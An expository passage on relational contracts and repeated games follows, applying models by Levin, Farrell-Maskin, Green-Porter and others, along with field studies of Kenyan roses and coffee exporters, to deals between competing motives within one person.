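| Effort with outside options worth 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 1 |

With δ at 0.3, a better outside option can make the parties worse off. When they have no outside option, they can sustain an effort of 0.6 and gain 0.42 a day. With an outside option worth 0.2, no deal holds and they get only 0.2. The option would have to be worth 0.42 for them to do as well as they would without one.

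Better courts can also make informal deals harder to sustain. Watson points out that in a one-off transaction, it never hurts for courts to be able to verify more, because the parties can write a contract that ignores the new evidence. In a repeated relationship, however, the parties can fall back on a formal contract if their informal deal breaks down. The better that contract would be, the less they lose by cheating.

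Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, model a firm that can pay one bonus for a result that a court can measure and another for the worker's true contribution, which only the firm and the worker can judge. The measurable result is an imperfect guide to that contribution. On some days effort raises the contribution but not the measure, and on others a little effort raises the measure without helping the firm. The paper cites the food company Heinz, which paid managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. Managers produced steady earnings growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying early for services.

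The model measures distortion by how much the effect of effort on the measurable result varies from day to day. The worker learns each day's effect before choosing his effort. In one numerical case, where the firm discounts the future at 8% per period, no informal bonus is credible if this variance is below about 0.92, because the firm would do too well with a formal contract after breaking its promise. The model's formulas imply that at a variance of 0.92 the firm earns only about 0.023 per period with a formal contract alone, compared with about 0.056 if it had no formal measure and relied on the informal bonus. The variance would have to fall to about 0.1 before the firm earned as much as it could without any formal measure.

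But formal and informal incentives can also support each other. If the variance is above about 3.2, a formal contract alone would lose money, so a firm that breaks its promise has to close. A better measure then makes the relationship more valuable without improving the firm's fallback, so the firm can credibly promise a larger informal bonus. When Baker and colleagues raise the discount rate to 9%, neither kind of incentive works alone, but the two together work for variances between about 3.2 and 10.3.

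Baker and colleagues think this may explain the pay system at Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment. Its workers earned about half their pay from a fixed rate per item. The rest was a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses came to roughly twice the firm's net income, so it must have been tempting not to pay them. They argue that the fixed rates made workers so productive that the firm had too much to lose by withholding the bonuses. The case fits the model, but one successful company cannot show that the fixed rates made the bonuses credible.

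An outside commitment device could strengthen or weaken a deal inside a person. Suppose the motive to work and the motive to rest have a plan for the evenings, and the person installs software that blocks distracting websites. If the software guarantees a tolerable evening even when the plan has collapsed, both motives have less reason to keep the plan. If it helps only when the motive to rest doesn't look for a way around it, it makes the plan more valuable and easier to sustain. To predict the effect, we need to know what the device would do after the deal broke down.

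### Hiring with and without enforcement

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, tested whether people form relational contracts when nobody enforces their agreements. In each session, seven participants played firms and ten played workers in a market that ran for fifteen periods. A firm could employ one worker at a time. It offered a wage and requested an effort level from 1 to 10, either publicly or privately to one worker. Each unit of effort earned the firm 10 points, while the highest effort level cost the worker 18 points in total.

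The experiment had three treatments. In one, the experimenters enforced the stated effort. In another, workers could choose any effort after accepting the wage, and everyone kept the same identification number throughout. In the last, workers also chose their effort, but the experimenters reshuffled the numbers every period so nobody could recognise a former partner.

When no one enforced effort, it averaged about 7 if participants could recognise one another and about 3 if they could not. Firms that could recognise workers mostly made private offers, shared the gains generously and stopped hiring workers who had shirked. When the experimenters enforced effort, firms mostly made public offers and long relationships were rare. Formal enforcement therefore replaced relational contracts in this market, as it does in part of Baker and colleagues' model. But enforcement here was perfect, so participants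 lost little by doing without relationships.

Linardi and Camerer (2010), in *Can Relational Contracts Survive Stochastic Interruptions?*, reproduced the contrast between high-quality private trade and low-quality public trade in two groups of participants. *Institutions and Contract Enforcement* reports similar behaviour in a market of eighteen periods, where high effort came mainly from workers in long relationships. In a labour-market game in Ghana, however, employers seldom lowered their offers after low effort and earned nothing on average, and neither competition nor information about workers' reputations raised effort significantly.

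Fear of unemployment might explain the high effort in the original market, because it had more workers than firms. *Competition & Relational Contracts* reports a version in which workers were scarce and could change firms at any time. Relational contracts still formed, because firms paid good workers more than the market average and those workers would have lost the difference by leaving. This fits MacLeod and Malcomson's condition that somebody must gain more inside the relationship than outside it.

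These experiments do not test Levin's constraint directly, because they did not vary δ. The markets also had a known last period, so cooperation among purely selfish players should have unravelled. Cooperation probably lasted because some participants cared about fairness and gave selfish ones a reason to imitate them until near the end, as a few stubborn players can do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experiments do not show whether the parts of an agent include anything like a fair-minded player.

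### What could one part pay another?

Levin's results depend on payments that move value from one party to the other without wasting any. Motives have no money, but a person's time, attention and later choices could serve the same purpose. After a productive afternoon, the rest motive might get the whole evening. For the evening to work as a payment, one part must be able to give it up after seeing what the other did, and the other must value it.

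Such compensation usually takes more from the giver than it adds for the receiver. In the shared day, a part that grabbed yesterday could make up for it by keeping the deal today while the other grabs. The first part then gets 0 instead of 3, and the other gets 5 instead of 3, so the giver loses 3 and the receiver gains only 2.

This waste limits what the parts can promise each other. Suppose every unit of reward costs the giver *k* units. In the effort example, a reward that covers the worker's cost then costs the manager *k* times *e*²/2. With no outside surplus, she is willing to pay it only if

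*ke*²/2 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (*e* − *ke*²/2),

so effort can be at most 2δ/*k*. With *k* at 1.5, as in the shared day, and δ at 0.3, the highest sustainable effort is 0.4 instead of 0.6.

The rest motive can take control this evening, but if the work motive offers it a free weekend next month, that offer is another promise the work motive may break. A deal that relies on such promises can't have the same terms every day, because each part's share of control will depend on what it did before and what the others still owe it. Watson points to work by Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017) on how relationships change over time when payments are restricted.

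If the parts have nothing to give each other, they can punish only by making things worse. Each part loses 2 on a day of mutual grabbing, so together they lose 4. When one part hands over a day as compensation, together they lose only 1. This difference might not matter if every part could see perfectly what the others did, because the threat of punishment would prevent cheating and no part would have to carry it out. But if a part sometimes appears to have cheated when it has not, the agent will suffer the losses from punishment repeatedly, even while every part is trying to keep the deal.

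## What happens when temptation jumps or the parties renegotiate?

So far, a part that cheats on the shared day has always gained the same amount, but real temptations vary. An old friend may turn up on a day set aside for work, or a deadline may make one evening far more valuable than the rest. Suppose that on one day in ten, at random, a part that grabs alone gets 9 instead of 5. Both parts know each morning whether it is such a day, and nothing else about the game changes.

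To keep the plan on a tempting day, a part must give up a gain of 6 to avoid losing 2 on every later day. Under grim trigger it does so only if

6 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ),

which gives δ ≥ 0.75. On ordinary days 0.5 would be enough, so a temptation that comes one day in ten determines how patient the parts must be to cooperate without a break. If δ is 0.6 and the parts made their plan without foreseeing such days, they will keep it until the first one and then abandon it for good.

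### Excusing the hardest days

The parts could agree beforehand that both may grab on tempting days and that this does not count as a breach. They then average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 a day, so a breach on an ordinary day costs 1.8 for each day that follows. Each part keeps the plan on ordinary days if

2 ≤ 1.8δ/(1 − δ),

or δ ≥ 0.53. Tempting days need no threat at all, because grabbing is the best reply to grabbing. The parts give up an average of 0.2 a day, and in return the plan survives at levels of patience where unbroken cooperation would collapse. If a share *f* of days is tempting, the threshold under this rule is 1/(2 − *f*), so it demands less patience than unbroken cooperation as long as fewer than two thirds of days are excused.

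Excusing both parts on a tempting day is wasteful, because a part that grabs alone gets 9. The parts could instead toss a coin on each tempting day and let the winner grab while the loser keeps to the plan. Each then averages 3.15 a day, and the deal holds if δ is at least 0.48. The loser gets 0 that day and could get 1 by grabbing, but it would lose more than that afterwards. With this rule, the tempting days make cooperation slightly easier than it was without them.

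Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner studied the same problem in 1986 for firms that collude on prices. When demand is unusually high, a firm gains more than usual by undercutting the others, but the later punishment costs it only the profits of ordinary times. In their model, the firms keep colluding during a boom but less strongly, lowering the agreed price just enough that undercutting no longer pays. A deal between two motives could work similarly by allowing each a little extra time on a tempting day.

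### When only one side knows the reason

All of these rules require both parts to recognise a tempting day. If only the work motive can recognise one, and there is no penalty for claiming one, it will do so every day. The deal can discourage this by letting the work motive grab on any day, provided that it keeps to the plan the next day while the rest motive grabs. With δ at 0.9, the work motive loses about 3 by repaying in this way, which is more than the 2 it gains by grabbing on an ordinary day but less than the 6 it gains on a tempting one. It will therefore grab only on tempting days.

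Jin Li and Niko Matouschek (2013) analysed a version of this problem in which a manager owes a worker discretionary pay and only the manager knows what paying would cost her that day. If she doesn't pay, he can't tell whether money is short or she is taking advantage of him. If he forgave her every time, she would be tempted to make false excuses, but if he left, he would end a good relationship over bad luck. In the best arrangement, his effort falls gradually while she fails to pay and recovers at once when she pays. These conflicts keep recurring even though both sides keep to the arrangement.

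A party may also conceal how much it would lose if the deal ended. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, considers a manager who alone knows whether her outside option is good or poor. In the previous section's example with δ at 0.5, a manager with no alternative is just willing to pay the bonus of 0.5 that rewards an effort of 1. A manager who could get 0.2 a day elsewhere has only 0.3 a day to lose, so she would promise the same bonus but not pay it. A worker who sees a 10% chance of this expects a bonus of only 0.45, which is enough for an effort of about 0.95. Once the manager has paid, he knows that she has no such alternative, and his effort can rise to 1.

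Halac shows that a manager cannot prove her commitment through the contract she offers. Any contract that let a committed manager demand more effort would appeal even more to an uncommitted one, who would get the effort without paying the bonus. If the manager sets the terms, the best arrangement is either a modest promise that both kinds of manager would keep or a generous one that the uncommitted kind eventually breaks. The generous promise is worth the risk only if the manager is likely enough to be committed. If the worker sets the terms, the incentive to mislead reverses, and a committed manager pretends to have good alternatives so that the worker won't ask for more.

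Halac's examples of broken promises include First Boston and Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut discretionary bonuses, and IBM, which abandoned an implicit promise not to lay off workers. Outsiders could not easily tell whether these firms had been hiding a lack of commitment or their circumstances had changed. The same doubt could arise inside a person, because a motive that no longer depends on the plan may behave like a committed one until it has to give something up.

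### Why both sides would cancel a punishment

A deal can also fail because the parties are too willing to drop the punishment for breaking it. Suppose the rest motive has just broken the plan and both parts follow grim trigger. Each will now get 1 a day, although they could return to 3 a day tomorrow. Neither can gain by abandoning the punishment alone, which is all that subgame perfection requires, but both would gain by agreeing to abandon it.

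Farrell and Maskin imagine the victim proposing that they overlook the breach and carry on cooperating. If the two parts believed beforehand that they could sustain cooperation, one breach gives them no reason to stop believing it. But a part that expects forgiveness also expects to get 5 today and 3 a day afterwards, which is better than never cheating. Making peace more easily after a breach therefore weakens the threat that was supposed to prevent it.

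To exclude such threats, Farrell and Maskin require an equilibrium to be weakly renegotiation-proof, which means that there is no history after which both players would be strictly better off switching to the play it prescribes after a different history. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same idea in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989). Grim trigger fails because both parts prefer the 3 a day that follows good conduct to the 1 a day that follows a breach. The one-day shutdown, which lowered the threshold for δ to 0.4, fails for the same reason.

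Grabbing every day passes the test because it prescribes the same thing after every history. So the test rules out implausible threats but doesn't ensure a good arrangement. Farrell and Maskin also define a stronger test, which an equilibrium fails if, at any point, another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would be better for both players. Daily grabbing fails this stronger test if the parts are patient enough to cooperate, but in some games no equilibrium passes it.

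### A punishment the victim wants to keep

The parts need a punishment that hurts the offender without leaving the victim worse off. One solution is for the offender to keep to the plan for one day after a breach while the victim grabs. Both then return to the plan. If the offender refuses, the punishment starts over the next day.

A part that cheats now gets 5 today and 0 tomorrow instead of 3 on both days. Cheating gains nothing if

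5 ≤ 3 + 3δ,

so the deal needs δ ≥ 2/3, compared with 1/2 under grim trigger. The offender must also be willing to repay. If it does, it gets 0 and then 3. If it grabs instead, it gets 1 and then 0, because the repayment is still due. It therefore repays if 3δ ≥ 1, which is true whenever δ is at least 2/3. The victim gets 5 on the day of repayment instead of 3, so it has no wish to cancel.

Unlike tit-for-tat, this rule doesn't treat the victim's retaliation as a fresh offence, so the dispute ends after one day.

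The threshold is higher because a single day's repayment is a mild punishment, not because the parties can renegotiate. Suppose δ is 1/2. One day of repayment is too little to deter cheating, but two days are so harsh that the offender would rather grab. If a second day follows the first with probability two thirds, the punishment is just severe enough to deter cheating and just mild enough for the offender to accept. The victim gains on each day of repayment, so it still won't agree to cancel the punishment.

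Eric van Damme proved in 1989 that mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, acknowledge that early versions of their notes had claimed otherwise. The prospect of renegotiation therefore changes which punishment the two parts should use, but not whether they can cooperate.

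Deals are harder to sustain in other games. Farrell and Maskin's general condition requires, for each possible offender, a combination of actions that gives the victim at least as much as the deal does and holds the offender below what the deal gives it, however well it responds. If such a combination exists for each player, sufficiently patient players can sustain the deal. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a counterexample to one step of the proof and repaired the proof with slightly more demanding conditions. The one-day repayment doesn't depend on that proof, because we can check it directly.

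A version of rock-paper-scissors shows how the condition can fail. The winner of each round gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Players average 1/3 each if they choose at random and 1/2 each if they take turns winning. But whatever the two do to punish an offender, the offender's best reply earns it at least as much as the victim gets. Any punishment that hurts the offender therefore also hurts the victim, so renegotiation leaves the players with 1/3 each.

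Renegotiation can also rule out very unequal deals. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that compete on price, the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least nearly a third of it. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any split that left both with some profit. The shared day has no such limit, because the victim can grab alone and collect 5, the most any plan could give it.

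### What happens if the talks fail

These tests assume that the parties will always move to a better arrangement if a credible one is available. They don't describe the bargaining or allow for it to break down. Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (2013) puts a negotiation at the start of every period. If the parties agree, they do what they agreed. Otherwise, they do what their last agreement prescribed for a disagreement, which may depend on how each has behaved.

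Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, set out assumptions that connect what the parties say in negotiation to what they do next. If one party proposes a way of continuing that their arrangement already allows after some other history, and the other accepts, they switch to it. They can also switch to the best arrangement that satisfies the theory's other rules. After a failed negotiation, their behaviour cannot depend on who made the last offer or what it was, so neither can threaten to punish the other for rejecting a particular proposal.

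Under this theory, mutual harm becomes credible again. Two parties would not agree to hurt each other, but they may do so while they have no agreement, as workers and firms do in strikes and lockouts. In the model they always reach an agreement, so the harm never happens. The threat of it still affects the terms, because each party gets what it would have had without an agreement plus a share of the gain from agreeing. That share measures the party's bargaining power.

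Watson applies the theory to the worker who chooses among three projects. Suppose a court enforces a bonus of 4 when the signal is high. The best project then costs the worker 11 and brings an expected bonus of 2, so he loses 9 by choosing it. He could get 0 by doing nothing. The best project produces a joint gain of 8 a day, and if the two could simply follow any self-enforcing plan, they could promise him all of it as a reward from the next day onward. He would choose the best project if

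9 ≤ 8δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

With bargaining, the manager can try to avoid handing over the reward when it falls due. The worker can respond by doing nothing useful until they agree, but this gets him only his share of the 8. If that share is π, the condition becomes

9 ≤ 8πδ/(1 − δ),

or δ ≥ 9/(9 + 8π). With equal bargaining power, δ must be at least 0.69. If the worker gets only a tenth of the gain, δ must be at least 0.92, and if he gets none of it, no δ is high enough. In Levin's constraint the whole surplus supports the promised payments, but here only the worker's share supports his reward. A manager who can always bargain him down therefore loses the better work that she could have had by being unable to.

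### Would motives forgive each other too easily?

The parts of one mind may be more exposed to renegotiation than two firms are. This is an inference, because the models describe players who can negotiate and do not specify which parts of a mind can. Firms have to arrange meetings and agree on wording, and they may be too angry to try. Two motives in one person are in constant contact, and deciding to start afresh tomorrow takes little effort. If a person resolves that one wasted evening will cancel the plan for the whole month, both motives have reason to drop the threat the next morning. A rule that gives the injured motive an extra evening would be more likely to survive, because that motive would lose the evening if the rule were dropped.

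Renegotiation weakens threats only if the parts have both easy communication and the ability to switch together from one pattern of behaviour to another. Motives that retaliate by habit, as many people seem to do in laboratory games, could not agree to call off a punishment, so their threats would remain effective. But they also could not negotiate an end to a long feud. On this reasoning, threats are most likely to fail when the parts can foresee the benefits of peace and act on them jointly.

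The experiment by Vespa and colleagues leaves this question open. Its players exchanged messages before the game, but the worry about renegotiation is about what players say after someone has broken the deal.

### Roses on Valentine's Day

Researchers can test how deals between firms respond to temptation, because market prices sometimes show what each side could gain by cheating. *Relational Contracts* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2023) reviews this research, including the pair's own 2015 study of Kenyan rose exporters. An exporter can sell through an auction in the Netherlands, which inspects the flowers and guarantees payment, or directly to a foreign buyer. Selling directly saves costs but leaves both sides exposed to cheating, because a court could not easily establish whether the roses arrived in good condition.

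In a direct sale, the exporter could cheat by selling the promised roses at auction when the price there is higher, and the buyer could cheat by keeping the roses and refusing to pay. The exporter would gain the difference between the auction price and the agreed price, and the buyer would gain the agreed price. Together, these temptations equal the auction value of the roses. If the deal holds, the future of the relationship must be worth at least that much to the two sides combined.

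The temptation usually peaks in the week of Valentine's Day, when auction prices are about 40% higher than in an average week and buyers want more roses. Both sides know this in advance and can limit the quantity they promise. If they promise as much as the relationship can support, a 1% rise in the auction price that week should reduce the quantity traded by 1%, but the same rise in other weeks should not. The data were consistent with this prediction, though they do not prove it. Assuming the parties were at this limit, Macchiavello and Morjaria estimate that the average relationship was worth 384% of its weekly turnover. If they were not, the figure is a lower bound.

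Violence after Kenya's December 2007 election unexpectedly struck some flower-growing regions but not others. Many exporters in the affected regions could not harvest all the roses they had promised and had to decide which buyers would go short. Exporters were most reliable towards buyers they had dealt with for a moderate time, and less reliable towards both newer and older partners.

Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this pattern by reputation. New relationships were not yet worth protecting, and in old ones the exporter had already proved itself. In relationships of intermediate age, a delivery made under difficult conditions could still convince the buyer that the exporter was reliable. They also found that relationships became more valuable as they aged, which doesn't fit models where the best terms stay the same every day. But they could not tell whether exporters knew their own reliability,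 as in a model like Halac's, or were learning about it along with their buyers. The violence also reduced what exporters could deliver instead of raising the price they could get by cheating, so we can't use it to learn how deals survive a jump in temptation.

### Coffee, airlines and other tests

A 2019 study of coffee by Arthur Blouin and Rocco Macchiavello comes closer to such a test. It covers 800 agreements for future delivery by more than 300 exporters in 21 countries. Some agreements fixed the price in advance, and others tied it to the world price on the delivery date. If the world price rises unexpectedly, an exporter with a fixed price can gain by selling its coffee to somebody else, while an exporter whose price rises with the market cannot. Blouin and Macchiavello measured surprises by comparing the price at delivery with the futures price when the parties signed.

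Large unexpected rises in the coffee price made exporters more likely to default on fixed-price contracts, but not on flexible-price ones. Defaults were rare, and about half seem to have been deliberate. Exporters defaulted more after price rises even when the coffee was in the warehouse and the farmers had been paid, so an inability to deliver cannot explain all the defaults. A flexible price works somewhat like an excuse rule, because it adjusts the deal when the temptation to default rises, but it does not insure the exporter against a price fall. Older relationships used fixed prices more often, presumably because both sides had enough at stake in the relationship to accept the risk of default.

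Coffee buyers also sometimes forgive suppliers when punishing them would hurt the buyers too. One buyer told the researchers that suppliers ask for better terms when the price goes up, and that his side accepts most of the time. Enforcing the contract was almost impossible, and refusing to buy from the supplier again was not always a good choice either. Still, buyers were more likely to drop suppliers who defaulted after a large price rise.

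Other studies reviewed by Macchiavello and Morjaria examine what happens when the value of future cooperation changes. Large American airlines outsource some routes to regional partners and rely on informal cooperation to exchange landing slots in bad weather. After the 2008 financial crisis, they were more likely to stop outsourcing a route if the whole relationship with the partner was worth less. In Colombia's energy market, bids from a group of suspected colluders collapsed after the government announced a reform that might have made collusion harder, but before the reform took effect. The theory predicts this response when a deal's future suddenly loses value.

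Competition can have a similar effect by improving outside options. Macchiavello and Morjaria studied around two hundred Rwandan coffee mills, using a model of suitable mill sites to separate the effect of competition from other local differences. Mills with more competitors nearby had fewer informal arrangements with farmers and performed worse, and an additional competitor left farmers worse off too. In a survey of German carmakers, by contrast, trust was greater where suppliers faced more competition. This may be because carmakers who expect to trade for a long time can keep more suppliers competing, so the survey does not show that competition created the trust.

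Deals that break under a shock may also re-form on different terms. In Sierra Leone, ice sellers used to serve their most loyal fishing boats first when the only manufacturer ran short. A second manufacturer then made ice more plentiful, so priority was worth less and the old relationships broke down. Later, sellers and boats formed new ones in which the sellers also offered credit.

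## What if the parts cannot see clearly what the others did?

In most of the examples so far, each part knew by evening whether the other had kept to the plan. Suppose instead that the work motive and the rest motive see only how the day turned out. A bad day, with little work done and little rest, occurs with probability 0.1 if both kept to the plan and 0.6 if one of them grabbed. Both parts see the same signal, so monitoring is public. The payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1 are now averages, and a part's own payoff gives it no information about the other beyond what is in the signal.

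### Punishing bad luck

Suppose both parts grab forever after the first bad signal. Even if neither ever cheats, the plan then lasts only ten days on average. Let *X* be the total that a part expects to gain from the plan beyond the 1 a day it would get from permanent grabbing. The plan earns it an extra 2 today and survives until tomorrow with probability 0.9, so

*X* = 2 + 0.9δ*X*, which gives *X* = 2/(1 − 0.9δ).

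A part that grabs gains 2 today and raises the chance that the plan ends tonight by 0.5. It therefore keeps to the plan if

2 ≤ 0.5δ*X*,

which requires δ to be at least about 0.71, compared with 0.5 when the parts could see each other's conduct. With δ at 0.9 the deal holds, but it is worth only as much as a steady 2.05 a day.

The parts do better if they grab for a fixed number of days after a bad signal and then return to the plan. The table compares several lengths for this punishment.

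| Days of grabbing after a bad signal | 4 | 7 | 14 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ at which the deal holds | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Average payoff with δ at 0.9 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.18 | 2.05 |

With δ at 0.9, a three-day punishment would be slightly too short to deter cheating. The parts can adjust its severity with a shared lottery, for example by grabbing forever with probability 0.28 after each bad signal and otherwise carrying on. This gives them 2.6 a day.

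If both parts are always treated alike, neither can average more than 2.6 a day, however patient they are. A grab gains 2 and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.5, so a bad signal must lower each part's future payoffs by at least 4 to deter it. Bad signals also occur on 10% of the days when both parts keep to the plan, so each part loses an average of at least 0.4 a day. More patient parts can spread the loss of 4 over a longer time, but they can't reduce it.

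This limit applies to pure, strongly symmetric equilibria, in which neither part randomises its actions and both act alike after every history. Randomising can help a little. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a bad signal has probability 0.1 if both players cooperate, 0.2 if one defects and 0.9 if both do. A defection is much easier to detect when the other player is also defecting, so a player that sometimes defects can better tell whether its partner is cooperating. This raises the highest equal payoff for patient players from 1 to about 1.04.

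In equilibrium neither part ever cheats, so both know that every bad signal is bad luck. They must punish it anyway to keep the threat credible, which makes renegotiation an even greater worry than it is after a real breach.

### Price wars that nobody started

Economists developed this reasoning to explain how firms could maintain a cartel when each sets its output in secret. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that face uncertain demand. They all see the market price, but a low price may result from either weak demand or a firm producing too much.

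In the model, as *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) describes it, the firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger. They then enter a price war, competing normally for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A lower trigger price leads to fewer price wars but makes cheating safer, and a longer price war deters cheating but loses more profit. The firms cannot earn the full monopoly profit because price wars occasionally break out even though they all keep to the agreement.

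A laboratory study, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, tested this theory together with Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of collusion during booms. Better monitoring made collusion easier, but better information about demand did not and sometimes reduced cooperation. The results gave both theories some support, though permanent price wars fitted the data better than the temporary ones the theories are known for. In the running example, permanent punishment is the most wasteful rule in the table.

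### Calculating with promises

Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, work with payoffs instead of strategies, which avoids the tedium of checking one rule after another to find the best equilibrium. Any equilibrium payoff combines what a player gets today with what it can expect from tomorrow on, given today's signal. That expected payoff must itself be an equilibrium payoff, or the players would not follow the strategies that produce it.

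When δ is 0.9, the parts can deliver a payoff of 1 by grabbing today and promising 1 whatever the signal. They can deliver 2.05 by keeping to the plan today and promising 2.05 after a good signal and 1 after a bad one. Every promised payoff is either 1 or 2.05, so Pearce and colleagues would call the set {1, 2.05} self-generating. They prove that every payoff in a self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff.

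The same idea can be used to find the limit. If the parts could promise each other up to 3 a day, then by keeping to the plan today and attaching the mildest sufficient penalty to a bad signal, they could deliver at most 2.96. No equilibrium that treats them alike can therefore give more than 2.96. If they can promise at most 2.96, they can deliver at most 2.92, and repeating the step brings the figure down to 2.6.

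Pearce and colleagues also show that efficient equilibria need only the most extreme promises. In the shared day, these are 2.6 and 1, and a bad signal triggers a lottery between them.

Some natural rules fail this kind of check. Levin considers a noisy prisoner's dilemma in which both players defect after a bad signal and return to cooperation after the first good one. This rule can fail if the players are too patient, because each would then rather cooperate during the punishment, and accept a lower payoff now, to bring the good signal sooner.

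### Two traces instead of one

With only one signal, the parts cannot tell which of them to blame, so they have to punish both. Suppose instead that each day can leave two separate traces. Unfinished work is a sign that the rest motive grabbed, and exhaustion is a sign that the work motive did. Each trace appears with probability 0.6 if the corresponding motive grabbed and 0.1 if it kept to the plan.

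The suspected part must still lose 4 to be deterred. If both parts grab as a punishment, the other part also loses 4, for a total of 8. If the suspected part instead makes amends by keeping to the plan while the other grabs, it loses 3 for every 2 that the other gains. When the suspected part loses 4 this way, the two parts together lose only about 1.3.

Patient parts can reduce even this loss by keeping a tally. Innocent bad traces point to each part equally often, so most marks against one part cancel out earlier marks against the other. The parts need to make amends only when the tally gets very uneven, and the more patient they are, the longer they can wait.

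Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994) prove a general result of this kind in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. Their central condition is that under some combinations of actions, no deviation by one player leads to the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another, so the players can statistically tell any two players' deviations apart. Sufficiently patient players can then get as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs. In the shared day, the standard version of the condition needs at least three possible outcomes, so a single good-or-bad signal cannot meet it.

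The parts still can't average exactly 3 each. To do that, they would have to keep to the plan every day, whatever signals they saw. But then no signal would have any consequences, so each part would grab.

### Why a private suspicion may go unpunished

With a shared signal, both parts at least know when a punishment starts. Under private monitoring, each part has only its own impression of the other. Suppose this impression is bad with probability 0.1 if the other part kept to the plan and 0.6 if it grabbed, and the two parts' errors are independent.

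Suppose both parts follow grim trigger, and the work motive gets a bad impression on the first day. Grim trigger starts by keeping, so the work motive knows the impression must be wrong. The rest motive doesn't know about this bad impression and, with probability 0.9, has a good impression of the work motive. If the work motive starts grabbing, the rest motive will probably soon notice and grab forever.

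With δ at 0.9, punishing gives the work motive a total of about 5.6 more than permanent mutual grabbing would, while ignoring the impression and carrying on gives it about 7.7 more. The work motive therefore does better by ignoring the impression, and so does the rest motive. But if both ignore bad impressions, nothing deters either from grabbing.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, explain that this rules out any equilibrium in which players cooperate for certain and then punish a single bad signal. One solution is for the parts to start with some doubt about each other. If there is a real chance that the rest motive always grabs, a bad signal is evidence that it does, and the work motive may have reason to stop cooperating.

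This solution can fail when the players are very patient, because they again prefer to overlook a bad signal. Theorists avoid this by dividing the repeated game into several separate ones. The parts might, for instance, judge Mondays only by earlier Mondays and Tuesdays only by earlier Tuesdays. A week then passes between rounds of each game, which lowers the effective discount factor.

### Making the other part indifferent

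In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found a different solution, called a belief-free equilibrium. Each player randomises in a way that makes the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever has happened so far, so neither needs to guess what the other has seen.

In the shared day with δ at 0.9, each part can start by keeping to the plan and then follow this rule.

| What the part did yesterday | Its impression of the other | Chance that it keeps today |
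|---|---|---|
| Kept | Good | 1 |
| Kept | Bad | 0.44 |
| Grabbed | Good | 0.28 |
| Grabbed | Bad | 0 |

Under this rule, a part can expect an average of 2.6 a day if the other is about to keep to the plan and 1.8 if it is about to grab. The difference of 0.8 a day is worth 8 in total. If a part grabs while the other keeps to the plan, it gains 2 today. Grabbing also raises the chance of a bad impression by 0.5, and a bad impression lowers the chance that the other keeps to the plan tomorrow by 0.56. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.56 × 8, or about 2, which equals the gain. If the other part is grabbing, keeping to the plan loses 1 today but gains 1 later, because it makes the other more likely to keep to the plan tomorrow.

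Both parts start by keeping the deal, so each gets 2.6 a day, which is the limit for symmetric rules with a shared signal. Private monitoring therefore doesn't have to make the parts worse off. But an indifferent part has no positive reason to use these particular probabilities, and follows the rule only because no alternative is better.

Later work showed that patient players can achieve much more with private signals. In 2006, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved a folk theorem for games in which each player's private signal is almost always accurate. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves the theorem without requiring such accuracy for almost all two-player games with private monitoring, provided that each player has enough possible signals. The players do not need to talk or observe a shared random draw.

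Communication makes the problem easier. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) allows players to send one another messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Patient players can then sustain payoffs better than those of a stage-game equilibrium if the signals can statistically distinguish among each player's possible actions. These theorems show that suitable strategies exist, but not that the parts of an agent would find them.

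### How much patience makes up for poor information?

The folk theorems hold the quality of the signals fixed and let δ approach 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, ask how much of each the players need. They prove that in any Nash equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

All three quantities are averages over the whole course of play. The variance measures how much a player's payoff changes from one period to another, which matters because a player whose payoff never changes cannot be facing rewards or punishments. To calculate detectability, take the difference that a deviation makes to the probability of each signal, square it, divide it by the signal's normal probability and add up the results. When a grab raises the probability of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.6, its detectability is

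0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9 ≈ 2.78.

If a grab raised the probability only from 0.1 to 0.2, its detectability would be 0.11, or one twenty-fifth as much. With the same gain and variance, δ/(1 − δ) would have to be twenty-five times as large. If the parts could just meet the bound with δ at 0.8 before, they would now need a δ of 0.99.

The bound applies to public and private monitoring alike. To prove it, Sugaya and Wolitzky imagine giving all the signals to a neutral mediator who privately advises each player what to do. The players can sustain at least as much cooperation with the mediator as without one, but they still cannot exceed the bound. If the parts of an agent have too little information between them, pooling it will not make their deal hold.

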